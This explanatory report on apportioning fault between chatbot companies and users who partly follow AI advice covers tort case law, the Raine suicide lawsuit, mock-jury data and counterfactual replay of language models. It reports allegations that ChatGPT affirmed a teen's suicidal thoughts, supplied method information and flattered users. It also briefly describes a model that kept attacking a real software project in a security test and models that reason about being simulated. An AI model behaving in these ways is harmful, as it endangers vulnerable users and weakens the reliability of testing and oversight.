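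In the English case of *Pidgeon v Doncaster Health Authority* (2002), a laboratory wrongly reported a woman's cervical smear as negative. Over the following years she declined repeated invitations to have another and developed cancer. The judge held that the authority was still liable despite her refusals, but reduced her damages by two-thirds because of them. In an American state that bars recovery at 50% or 51% fault, she would have recovered nothing.

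### Departures that come after the advice

People who partially follow advice usually depart from it after receiving it, so the rule for later conduct could cover most chatbot cases. The Supreme Court of New Jersey applied this rule to such a departure in *Judy Komlodi v. Anne Picciano, M.D.* (2014). Michelle Komlodi had back pain and a known addiction to drugs and alcohol. Her doctor prescribed a skin patch that slowly releases fentanyl, a powerful opioid, over 72 hours. Komlodi swallowed the patch and suffered severe brain damage.

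Because her misuse came after the allegedly careless prescription, the court approved the trial judge's decision to instruct the jury on avoidable consequences and not on comparative negligence, which would have brought in the 51% bar. If courts treated chatbot advice the same way, the car owner's failure to use stands could reduce the award, but a share of fault above 50% would not automatically defeat the claim.

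Companies can answer that a negligence claim needs an injury, so a court outside medicine could say that the wrong was incomplete until the car fell. Working without stands would then be ordinary comparative fault. That seems the more natural reading for car repair, where the user is not under anyone's continuing care.

The choice between the two readings can decide the case. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a chemotherapy patient with a fever to wait two days before getting treatment, and the patient waits five. Immediate treatment would have prevented any loss, treatment after two days would have limited it to $30,000, and treatment after five leaves a loss of $100,000. If the court treats the loss from the extra three days as avoidable, the patient recovers $30,000. If the jury instead assigns the patient 70% of the fault for the whole loss, the patient still recovers $30,000 in California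 but gets nothing in New Jersey.

Responsibility for the crushed hand is harder to divide, because stands would probably have prevented the whole injury. The owner would recover nothing under a strict avoidable-consequences rule. *Ostrowski* softens the rule by letting juries express the reduction as a percentage, but the court accepted that some claimants would still recover little or nothing.

Axle stands also resemble seat belts. A driver's decision not to wear a belt comes before the crash and does not cause it, but makes the injuries worse. New Jersey treats this as a reason to reduce the damages for those injuries. A car owner could argue that stands work the same way, since they do not stop a car from slipping off its jack but do stop it from reaching the person underneath. The comparison is imperfect because the owner would not have been injured at all without reaching under the car.

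### How far a chatbot resembles a doctor

New Jersey is lenient partly because health professionals have a special responsibility for sick people. A court might not extend that responsibility to a general-purpose chatbot, particularly if the company has told users not to rely on it for medical care. But the parents of Bowen Wan, who died after reducing her epilepsy medication, allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed her tapering schedule, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

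Azzara could feel the weak pulse in Ostrowski's foot and order a blood test, but a chatbot cannot examine anyone and depends largely on what the user chooses to type or photograph. Lying to a chatbot is therefore more serious than lying to a clinician. A user who invents a doctor's approval to obtain a dose removes the only protection the chatbot could offer and should bear a large share of the fault.

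Honest omissions, which were common in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, are different because ordinary users often don't know which facts matter. Doctors deal with this by asking questions, and a company can design a chatbot to do the same.

In other respects a chatbot may have more information than a doctor. It may have months of earlier conversations, and it can be told that a user is departing from its advice while there is still time to respond. Azzara could not see Ostrowski smoking at home. A chatbot that receives the message "no stands, going under now" can immediately tell the owner to stop. If it instead explains how to find the leak, the company will struggle to put most of the fault on the owner, because its product had a clear chance to prevent the injury.

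This argument depends on what information the system received. If an owner closes the app after reading the first answer, the chatbot receives nothing more to respond to, so it resembles a printed manual more than a doctor.

### The Raine case

The most prominent dispute about a user's own fault concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to PC Gamer, they allege that ChatGPT told him his thoughts were valid and later gave him information about suicide methods. They also say it offered to help him write a suicide note. The law firm Tyson & Mendes summarises their complaint as saying that ChatGPT did not end the conversation, alert his parents or direct him to human help, although OpenAI had built it to refuse some other requests, including some involving copyright.

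OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Carrier Management reports that OpenAI also said Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and been ignored.

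In its answer, OpenAI also blames Adam directly. Futurism quotes its claim that his misuse of the product led or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". This wording covers two defences, under which OpenAI owes nothing if his conduct was the sole cause of the death and a reduced amount if it was a partial cause. Lawyers routinely plead both at an early stage to keep their options open, so the wording does not show which one OpenAI will rely on at trial.

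OpenAI bases part of its misuse argument on its terms of use. As Gizmodo describes the filing, OpenAI says Adam was not supposed to use ChatGPT without his parents' permission, and that its rules forbid using it for suicide or self-harm. Breaking a rule does not reduce an award unless the breach contributed to the harm, so OpenAI would have to show what difference parental permission would have made. It would also have to explain what it did to check users' ages.

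The ban on self-harm also weakens OpenAI's claim, made in the same passage of its answer, that Adam's use was "unforeseeable". A company that bans a particular use has plainly foreseen it, so the rule is better evidence that OpenAI disapproved of such use than that it could not have expected it.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing". He said the company was trying to find fault in everyone else, and was even blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management reports.

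The family alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. Both sides' counts could be accurate, because a reply can recommend a helpline and then discuss suicide.

The more than 100 referrals support OpenAI's case to the extent that Adam understood them and could have acted on them. They also suggest that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and that its usual response was not working. A doctor who gave the same patient the same leaflet 100 times would have to explain why they tried nothing else. The date and content of each referral therefore matter more than the total. A referral that ended the discussion is much better evidence for OpenAI than one after which the system gave him the help he had asked for.

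Under California's pure comparative fault rule, Adam's share of the fault would reduce his parents' award but would not defeat the claim unless it reached 100%. If people around him were also found at fault for ignoring his cries for help, as has been alleged, OpenAI would not have to pay their share of the non-economic loss.

No court appears to have decided any of these questions. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated this case with eleven others. OpenAI supported coordination, but Adam's father opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a judge took charge of the group and barred further challenges to the pleadings in the meantime. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

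### Age, illness and encouragement

American courts generally compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. A jury in the *Raine* case would therefore ask what it could fairly expect of a 16-year-old. This should lower Adam's share of the fault, but not necessarily to zero. His age could also raise the company's share, because the company should have taken more care if its system had evidence that the user was a child.

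Illness can affect the user's share of fault by reducing what they were capable of doing to protect themselves. In *Komlodi*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey said that the next jury must consider Michelle's capacity to look after herself in light of her addiction. Her doctor had known about the addiction and had testified that craving can overcome an addict's will.

Illness may also be the reason the defendant had to be careful. New Jersey's courts have warned that comparing fault can weaken a duty to protect vulnerable patients from themselves, because the patient's failure to take care is what the hospital should guard against. English law is less protective. In *Reeves*, the House of Lords halved the damages for a prisoner's suicide even though the police had a duty to prevent it.

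This reasoning is weaker for a person who can still take care of themselves. *Del Tufo v. Twp. of Old Bridge*, a 1996 New Jersey decision, concerned arrestees who fall ill in custody after taking illegal drugs. The court allowed the police to raise comparative negligence as long as the arrestee was capable of self-protection. A diagnosis alone therefore does not excuse a chatbot user. Epilepsy, for example, does not by itself prevent someone from understanding a warning about stopping medication, although they may reasonably believe a chatbot that assures them stopping is safe.

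Encouragement from the chatbot should reduce the user's share of the fault because it changes what the user knows about the risk. Suppose the car owner writes that they have no stands and asks whether a quick look would be all right. If the chatbot says yes, an owner who goes ahead is following its latest advice. The owner may still be somewhat careless for believing it, since most people can see that a car on a jack might fall. But most of the fault for going without stands should then move to the company.

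Some of the lawsuits against OpenAI allege a more general kind of encouragement. The petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order describes a product with "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", meaning it tends to agree with people and flatter them. Winters alleges more specifically that ChatGPT often mixed its medical advice with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A pastor might find such advice especially hard to dismiss.

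The encouragement has to concern the decision that led to the harm. Praise for the owner's mechanical skill probably contributed to overconfidence, while unrelated praise, such as for their cooking, did not. The user's part in producing the encouragement also matters. If the chatbot warns an owner four times and encourages them only when they ask the same question a fifth time, a jury could fairly treat that encouragement as something the owner sought.

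### How mock jurors divide fault

The mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues offers some evidence about how ordinary people would choose these percentages. The 199 participants each judged two of four stories in which a generative AI system played some part in a $100,000 loss, producing 398 records. In the first phase, they divided the fault among the injured person, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. In the second, they learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and divided the fault again without it. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more.

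In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The study then examined where the AI's share of the fault went in the second phase. It defined leakage as any part of that share that went to the injured person or the user, and measured it in two ways. Three participants who gave identical answers in the first phase illustrate the difference between the two measures.

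| | Injured person | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second phase, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second phase, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second phase, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The absolute measure assumes that the company should take over the AI's whole share of fault. The first participant moved all of it to the company, so there was no leakage. The second and third moved fault to the injured person and the user, which counts as leakage. By this measure, leakage occurred in 71 of 97 records, or 73%.

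The proportional measure instead assumes that everyone's share should grow in the same ratio. The second participant's answer fits this assumption, since each remaining share rose by about 18% of its original size. Only the third participant's answer counts as leakage, because the injured person and the user received more than their proportional shares while the company's share fell. On this measure, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 records, or 27%. The calculation leaves out two records in which the AI received all the fault, because there are no other shares to scale up.

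American courts often use proportional scaling when a defendant cannot pay, but a bankrupt defendant is a separate party, whereas a chatbot is the company's own product. An employee, whose fault the law adds to the employer's, may be a closer comparison. Nguyen and colleagues note that in one Pennsylvania case the court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45% and held the employer responsible for 64%. This favours the absolute measure, as does California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy. So the 73% figure is probably the better guide to how often jurors would depart from what the law should require, although some people may have changed their answers simply because they were asked twice. The experiment had no control group that divided the fault again without learning that the AI was excluded.

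The story closest to partial following is the weight-loss plan, in which a man with a kidney condition fasted on his friend's advice and ignored the AI's instruction to see a doctor. The researchers wrote the story so that he would deserve about half of the fault, but participants in the second phase assigned him an average of 64.3%. With that share, he would recover $35,700 of his $100,000 bill in California and nothing in a state that bars recovery at 50% or 51% fault.

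That result should worry claimants who ignored a specific warning. It is weaker evidence about the company's share, because in the story the diet clearly did no harm. One participant nevertheless raised that share from 0% to 10% in the third phase, after wondering whether the company could have trained the AI to ask about existing conditions in several ways. Unlike the car owner, nobody in the four stories both followed flawed advice and ignored a sound precaution.

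Participants were better at ranking the parties by fault than at assigning percentages. Each participant said who had caused the harm, who should have prevented it and who could have. In the second phase, the party with more of these grounds for blame, according to the participant's own answers, received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But two parties with identical grounds received percentages within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. A claimant whose true share is close to half could therefore win or lose a large award because of a difference in percentages that has little to do with the facts.

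Telling participants about the financial consequences seldom changed the result. In the third phase, 3.9% of records crossed the cut-off among participants who learned about a rule with one, compared with 2.3% among those who did not. One participant reduced the injured person's fault from 50% to 49%, a change worth $51,000 under the 50% bar, and gave almost the same reasons as before. Real jurors may respond more strongly, since they see the people whose money is at stake. An observational study of actual verdicts, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely than those in pure comparative-fault states to assign a claimant more than 50% of the fault.

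The researchers propose making careless deployers and users jointly liable for harm involving generative AI, as the European Union already does for companies liable for the same defective product. This would protect an injured person when jurors shift blame to a user who has no money. It would not help the car owner, who is both the user and the injured person. Any share of the blame that jurors shift from the AI to the owner, in either role, reduces the owner's award by that share.

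## Counterfactual analysis of an incident

Jurors who see a case the same way can still choose quite different percentages of fault. An investigator can give them a firmer starting point through counterfactual analysis, which estimates how likely the injury would have been if the advice, or the owner's response to it, had been different. All the probabilities for the car case below are invented.

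### A causal model of the four links

A structural causal model describes an incident as a set of variables, with equations that show how each one depends on the others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, separate the variables that the equations explain from background factors that the model takes as given. An incident involving advice needs an equation for each of the four links:

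- The advice depends on the conversation, the model and its settings, and the random draws that the software makes while generating an answer.
- The uptake depends on the advice and on what the user already believed or planned.
- The user's conduct depends on the uptake and on circumstances, such as whether the user owns axle stands.
- The harm depends on the conduct and on physical conditions, such as the slope of the drive.

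To find out what would have happened with a different answer, the investigator first uses the evidence to infer the background factors. In this case, the owner had no stands and the drive sloped slightly. The investigator then changes the answer, keeps the other equations the same and works out whether the injury still happens. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) formalizes the first step by using the observations to update the probabilities of the background factors. Without the first step, the result would be a forecast for car owners in general, many of whom have stands and a level garage.

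The result also depends on which variables the causal model includes. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws count as causes. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw does. Similarly, if a model contains only "wrong jacking point" and "injury", it represents a sill that buckled and a jack that sank into soft ground in the same way.

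### Four baselines

Suppose a car slips off its jack with probability 0.30 if the jack is at the wrong point and 0.01 if it is at the right one. Suppose also that a slip injures a person reaching underneath with probability 0.5 without stands and 0.02 with them. The risk of injury in each situation is the probability of a slip multiplied by the probability that a slip causes injury.

| | No stands | Stands |
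|---|---|---|
| Wrong jacking point | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| Right jacking point | 0.005 | 0.0002 |

The owner faced a risk of 0.15. The investigator compares the real course of events with an alternative one, called the baseline, and the choice of baseline determines whether 0.15 is much higher than the risk should have been.

Two of the useful baselines need further assumptions. Suppose that without ever consulting the chatbot, the owner would have had a 40% chance of picking the wrong point and would still have gone without stands. The risk would then have been 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.005, or 0.063. Suppose also that if the chatbot had refused to answer, 30% of such owners would have given up and the rest would have relied on their own judgment. The risk after a refusal would then have been 0.7 × 0.063, or 0.044.

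| Baseline | What happens instead | Question it answers | Risk of injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | The chatbot gives the right point, and the owner still uses no stands | Did the flaw make a difference? | 0.005 |
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to help | Would declining have prevented the injury? | 0.044 |
| Next-best source | The owner never asks the chatbot | Did using the chatbot leave the owner worse off? | 0.063 |
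| Full compliance | The owner uses the wrong point, but with stands | Did the departure make a difference? | 0.006 |

The sound-advice baseline is closest to the legal but-for test, and the refusal baseline fits a claim that the chatbot should never have answered.

The next-best source is the natural baseline for a regulator who wants to know whether chatbots make home repairs more dangerous. It also appeals to defendants. OpenAI used it when it replied to the Florida State University lawsuit that anyone could have found the same facts in public sources. But using this baseline to decide liability makes bad advice look harmless whenever the user's other sources are just as bad. If two homeowners received the same bad answer, the one with a knowledgeable neighbour would have a strong claim, while the one with an ignorant neighbour would have hardly any.

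Comparing the outcome with what would have happened under full compliance usually shows how much the user's departure from the advice harmed them, but it can also show that the departure helped. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the user cautiously takes half of it, full compliance would have been worse, so the company could hardly fault the user for departing from the advice.

### The probability of necessity

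The probability of necessity is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without a factor, given that the factor and the harm both occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that under two assumptions it equals:

probability of necessity = (risk with the factor − risk without it) ÷ risk with the factor

The share of the risk attributable to the flaw in the advice is (0.15 − 0.005) ÷ 0.15, or about 0.97. For the missing stands, it is (0.15 − 0.006) ÷ 0.15, or 0.96. For the chatbot's answer, it is lower, at 0.71 compared with a refusal and 0.58 compared with the next-best source. All four figures are correct, but each compares the incident with a different alternative, so a figure is useful only if its baseline is stated.

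The formula assumes no confounding, which means that cases with and without the factor do not differ in any other way that affects the harm. If people who use the wrong jacking point also tend to have rusty cars, accident records will make the wrong point look more dangerous than it is. The formula also assumes monotonicity, which means that the factor never prevents the harm. In the car case, this requires that no car that stayed up on the wrong point would have slipped off the right one.

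Without monotonicity, the formula gives only a minimum, and the maximum is usually 1. The figure of 0.58 for the next-best source therefore becomes a range of 0.58 to 1. Knowing something about the mechanism can greatly narrow this range. If the owner would have chosen the same wrong point without the chatbot, the same car on the same drive would presumably have slipped in the same way. The chatbot then made no difference in 40% of such injuries, so the figure cannot exceed 0.60. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops general methods for narrowing such ranges when only part of the causal structure is known.

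Confounding can cause larger errors. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, so the formula gives a probability of necessity of only 0.125. Outside the trial, patients choose whether to take the drug, and half do. Among those who take it, 2 in 1,000 die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who do not.

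Together, the records and the trial prove that the drug is harmful. When patients choose for themselves, 15 in 1,000 die. According to the trial, 14 in 1,000 would die if nobody took the drug. The difference of 1 death per 1,000 patients is exactly the number of deaths among people who chose the drug, so every one of them would have lived without it. The drug looks protective in the records because patients who were going to die anyway avoided it.

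People also choose whether to ask a chatbot. An experiment that assigns volunteers to use one would measure its average effect on them, but people who choose to ask one where to put a car jack may know less about cars than the volunteers, and so depend more on the answer. An investigator would therefore want records of ordinary use as well as the experiment.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often looked for a factor that more than doubles the risk, which means a relative risk above 2. With no confounding, this guarantees a probability of necessity above 0.5, which corresponds to "more likely than not". In the car case, the flaw's relative risk is 30 when compared with sound advice, far above the threshold, but only 2.4 when compared with the next-best source.

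The formula leaves out what happened between the cause and the harm, and Tian and Pearl accept that this makes it too crude for events with several stages. Suppose that soft ground accounts for 0.01 of the slip probability at either jacking point, and a buckling sill accounts for the other 0.29 at the wrong one. If an engineer finds that the sill buckled, the flaw was almost certainly necessary for the slip. If the jack sank into the ground, the flaw made no difference. The figure of 0.97 is the average of these two answers, weighted by their probabilities given a slip (0.29 ÷ 0.30 for the sill). An investigator therefore learns far more from inspecting the car than from refining the slip rates.

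The formula also treats each factor as either present or absent, but the gardener could have mixed the weedkiller at many strengths. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the bounds to factors with more than two values.

### Why the probabilities do not add up to one

The probabilities for the flaw and the missing stands can add up to 1.93 because both can be necessary for the same injury. The table shows what would have prevented the injury in 1,000 cases like the owner's, assuming monotonicity and no connection between the reasons a car might slip from the right point and the reasons stands might fail to protect someone.

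| What would have prevented the injury | Cases out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Either the right jacking point or stands | 928 |
| Only the right jacking point | 39 |
| Only stands | 32 |
| Neither by itself | 1 |

The flaw was necessary in 967 of these cases and the missing stands in 960, and both were necessary in 928. Necessity shows that each factor mattered, but not how badly anyone behaved. If a court scaled the two probabilities down to total 100%, it would put almost exactly half the fault on each side. The same method would divide the fault for a burglary equally between the burglar and a householder who left a window open, since both were necessary for the burglary.

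### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern offer a measure for cases in which a factor contributed to an outcome without being necessary for it. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

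The flaw and the missing stands each have a degree of responsibility of 1 in the typical car case, because avoiding either would have prevented the injury. The measure is more informative about deaths like Sam Nelson's, if any two of his three substances would have been enough to kill him. The death would then depend on the Xanax only if one of the other two were absent, so the Xanax would score 1/2.

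This measure reflects a value judgment that each contributor becomes less responsible as the number of contributors grows. That may be reasonable for voters, but it is much less so for wrongdoers, because a company could lower its score by pointing out that several other people were also careless. The measure also gives every but-for cause the full score of 1, however innocent it was. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives open to each person, both of which matter for moral judgment. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that considers what is normal or typical, as people do when they decide what to call a cause.

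Chockler and Halpern also define a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected their act to have, given what they knew. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that courts may care more about what somebody should have known than what they did know.

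This measure shows how the wrong answer affected the owner's choice. An owner who trusted the jacking point would have expected going without stands to add 0.0048 to the risk of injury (0.005 − 0.0002). An owner who knew the point was wrong would have expected it to add 0.144 (0.15 − 0.006), 30 times as much. If the company should have known that the answer was wrong and that 20% of owners would go without stands, it should have expected the flaw to add 0.2 × 0.145 + 0.8 × 0.0058, or about 0.034, which is seven times the trusting owner's figure. The result depends heavily on what the company should have known, which is for a court to decide.

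### Shapley shares

In cooperative game theory, the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its members. In an injury case, it divides the extra risk among the faults that produced it. The investigator starts with no faults, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and averages the risk each one adds. In the car case, the two faults together raised the risk from 0.0002 to 0.15, an increase of 0.1498.

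| Order | Added by the flaw | Added by the missing stands |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw first | 0.0058 | 0.1440 |
| The missing stands first | 0.1450 | 0.0048 |
| Average | 0.0754 | 0.0744 |

Unlike the probabilities of necessity, these figures add up to the total increase, with 50.3% assigned to the flaw and 49.7% to the missing stands, so they can be mistaken for shares of fault. The flaw alone would have added only 0.0058, and the missing stands alone only 0.0048. The remaining 0.1392, or 93% of the increase, exists only because the two faults occurred together, and no fact about the accident determines how to divide it. The Shapley method splits it equally because it treats all factors alike. That is a rule about fairness, and it is a poor fit for a case involving a company that ignored complaints and an owner in a hurry.

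The shares also depend on how the investigator counts the factors. If the company persuades the investigator to list "reached under the car" separately from "used no stands", there are three factors and the flaw's share drops from 50% to 33%, even though the accident is the same. Degrees of responsibility do not have this weakness, since the flaw would still score 1.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that the Shapley method gives more blame to whoever contributes more to a task, which may not match people's intuitions about working together. Their own method compares the decisions a person and an AI system make together with those the person would have made alone (the next-best-source baseline). Blame starts from the increase in the probability of a bad outcome, here 0.15 − 0.063 = 0.087. They then reduce the blame if the AI system saved time or money.

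They also sort individual bad outcomes into avoidable ones, which the person alone would not have produced, and inevitable ones, which would have happened anyway. They hold the AI system and whoever designed its mechanism for flagging doubtful cases to a human responsible for avoidable outcomes. For an inevitable outcome, the human is responsible if the system flagged the case. Otherwise the system and the designer are responsible, even though a flag would not have prevented the outcome.

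This last rule sets a standard for how a responsible system should behave. A tort court could not use it to find causation, because it would make a company pay for an injury that its product did not affect. Its advantage is that Qi, Schölkopf and Jin state the standard openly, whereas the equal split in the Shapley calculation is easy to mistake for a measurement.

### Replaying the model

Replay means running the same model again on the recorded conversation. It can show how often the model gives the flawed answer and which parts of the conversation led to it.

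A language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong answer another. If an investigator replays the car owner's conversation 200 times and gets the wrong jacking point 180 times, the estimated error rate is 90%, with a sampling error range of about 85% to 93%.

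This rate matters more for deciding whether the company was careless than for establishing what the owner read, which is already in the log. A flaw that appears in 90% of answers should turn up in almost any test, but a company that asks the question 50 times has a 36% chance of missing a flaw that appears in 2% of answers.

The investigator can then change one element of the conversation at a time. Suppose the wrong answer appears in 90% of replays of the original conversation and in 5% of replays in which the owner gives the make of car. This would be good evidence for the owner's argument that the system should have asked about the make. If the rate stays at 90%, the model probably has the wrong information about that car, and asking would not have helped.

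Longer conversations are harder to replay. If the investigator changes the chatbot's second reply, the user's third message may no longer make sense, because it responds to something the chatbot did not say in the replay. A replay is therefore most reliable when it stops at the first answer after the change.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a UK AI Security Institute security test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. The model kept attacking even after they added many clarifications that the target was a real person. They simulated responses from the outside world, and warn that some models reason about being in a simulation, which may affect the models' behaviour.

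### Holding the randomness fixed

When an investigator changes the conversation and runs the model once more, the answer may differ because of the change or because of fresh random draws. Repeating the run many times averages out the randomness. Alternatively, the investigator can keep the original random draws and change only the conversation. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Benz and colleagues, 2024) made this possible with a method called the Gumbel-Max model.

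For each possible token, the software adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with the probability the model assigned to it. The investigator can find out what the model would have written after a different question by recalculating the probabilities and adding the same random numbers as before.

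Suppose one word determines whether the model's answer about the car is right. The model gives "middle" (of the sill), the wrong word, a probability of 0.6 and "reinforced" a probability of 0.4, and the log shows "middle". If the owner had mentioned the make of car, the probabilities would have been 0.3 and 0.7. With new random draws, the model would answer the changed question wrongly 30% of the time.

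With the original draws, the model would be wrong 50% of the time. The original question produces "middle" in 60% of all possible draws. The changed question produces it in 30%, all of which fall within that 60%, and 30 ÷ 60 is one half. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always makes the token in the log more likely than it would be with fresh draws.

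The difference could decide a case where the standard is "more likely than not". On fresh draws, mentioning the make would have led to the right answer with a probability of 70%, which meets the standard. On the original draws, the probability is exactly 50%, which does not. The formula for the probability of necessity also gives 50%, (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6, because in this two-word example the Gumbel-Max model has the same effect as assuming monotonicity.

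If the company stored the state of its random-number generator for each token, the investigator can recover the original draws and get a definite answer instead of a probability. Chatzi and colleagues explain that reusing the initial seed is not enough, because changing the length of the text shifts which random number goes with which token. If nobody stored the states, the investigator can use the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2024) to infer from the text which random numbers could have produced it. Many sets of numbers will fit, so the method gives a range of possible answers.

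A definite answer is less conclusive than it seems because it depends on the method used to pick tokens. Chatzi and colleagues show that two methods can have identical probabilities and still give different answers about what the model would have written after a different question. This difference doesn't show up in ordinary use, so sampling can't settle which method is right. A company whose service used the Gumbel method could say that it was replaying the real mechanism, but a court might reasonably object that liability should not depend on how a random-number generator was programmed. Fresh random draws seem better for judging how a safer design would have performed, while reusing the original draws is useful for finding which part of a conversation affected the answer.

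A trivial change can have a large effect even when the model's random draws are kept fixed. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a magic island and ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve and kept the same random draws. The opening stayed the same, but the captain was reunited with her lost love. In a larger test on 2,000 prompts, text they generated with the original draws stayed closer to the original than text they generated with fresh draws, but it still changed.

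An investigator should also try changes that ought not to matter, such as mentioning the owner's name or the colour of the car. If the model gives the correct jacking point in 60% of replays that mention the make and 50% of replays that mention the colour, the make has little to do with the correction.

### When an exact replay is impossible

Even with the same model, settings and random draws, a commercial service may not reproduce an earlier answer. The service processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds each sum, a different order can produce a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the software picks, and everything after that may be different. Repeated sampling still works fairly well because it doesn't require reproducing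 a single answer, but methods that fix the random draws are much less reliable under these conditions.

Companies also retire models, often long before a lawsuit reaches trial. Replaying the conversation on a successor shows how the successor behaves, which may differ from how the original did. The successor may give the right jacking point because the company fixed the flaw, or give the wrong one even though the older model was better. Even a model with the same name may have new instructions from the company, a different search tool or a different record of the user's earlier chats. An investigator who cannot obtain the original system has to rely on the log for what the model said, and should not claim to know how often the model would have given the same answer.

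### The user cannot be replayed

An investigator can restore a model to its state before the conversation, but can't do the same for the owner, who remembers the accident. The investigator also can't repeat the owner's decision 200 times to measure how often they would fetch the stands. The best substitutes are the owner's earlier conduct and how often similar people follow such advice, but both leave considerable doubt.

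Experiments on other people can help estimate whether a firmer warning would have changed what the user did. Researchers could give some volunteers the original answer and others a version with a firmer warning, then count how many in each group reach under a car that, unknown to them, has been secured. This would measure behaviour rather than just intentions. But the volunteers would know they were being watched, and a rate for a group would still not establish what this particular user would have done.

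Simulated users are cheap enough to run thousands of times, which makes them useful for studying how the model responds. An investigator could have them ask about the jack in hundreds of wordings, some mentioning a lack of stands and some not, to find out when the chatbot asks a follow-up question. Simulated users can also continue a conversation after an altered reply, which a recorded user cannot.

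Simulated users are a poor guide to what the owner would have done. A simulated owner reads the whole answer, never gets cold or impatient, and doesn't have to drive to a shop for a pair of stands. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did much better than real ones, so simulated users would probably exaggerate how often people obey a good warning. That error would favour the claimant when the complaint is about a missing warning, but it would favour the company if its lawyers used simulated users to argue that any sensible person would have used stands.

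### Reporting a range

Every probability in the calculation is uncertain, and a single figure such as 0.58 does not show this. The next table therefore varies the inputs. It also drops the earlier assumption that the owner would certainly have followed a correct answer, and assumes that an owner who did not follow it would have used the wrong point anyway.

| | Least favourable to the owner | Central | Most favourable to the owner |
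|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slip at the wrong point | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chance of a slip at the right point | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Chance that the owner would have followed a correct answer | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the owner alone would have picked the wrong point | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Probability of necessity against sound advice | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Probability of necessity against the next-best source | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

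The outer columns set every input to its extreme at once, so the true value is probably nearer the middle. But in every column, the probability that the flaw made a difference, compared with sound advice, is well above one half. An expert could therefore tell a court with some confidence that the flaw probably made a difference, without defending an exact figure.

The range for the next-best source runs from well below one half to well above it, so the expert should not say that the owner was probably worse off for using the chatbot. With the central slip rates, that conclusion fails if the owner would have picked the wrong point more than about 48% of the time. Better slip tests would hardly help, and the investigator would learn more by finding out whether the owner had jacked up that car before and where they had put the jack.

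## What developers need to log

Developers have no record of where a car owner put the jack on earlier repairs, but they may hold the only exact copy of the answer the owner read. Once they delete it, nobody can reliably reconstruct it. Developers therefore have to decide in advance what to keep, even though almost none of their users' conversations will ever matter to a court.

### From question to record

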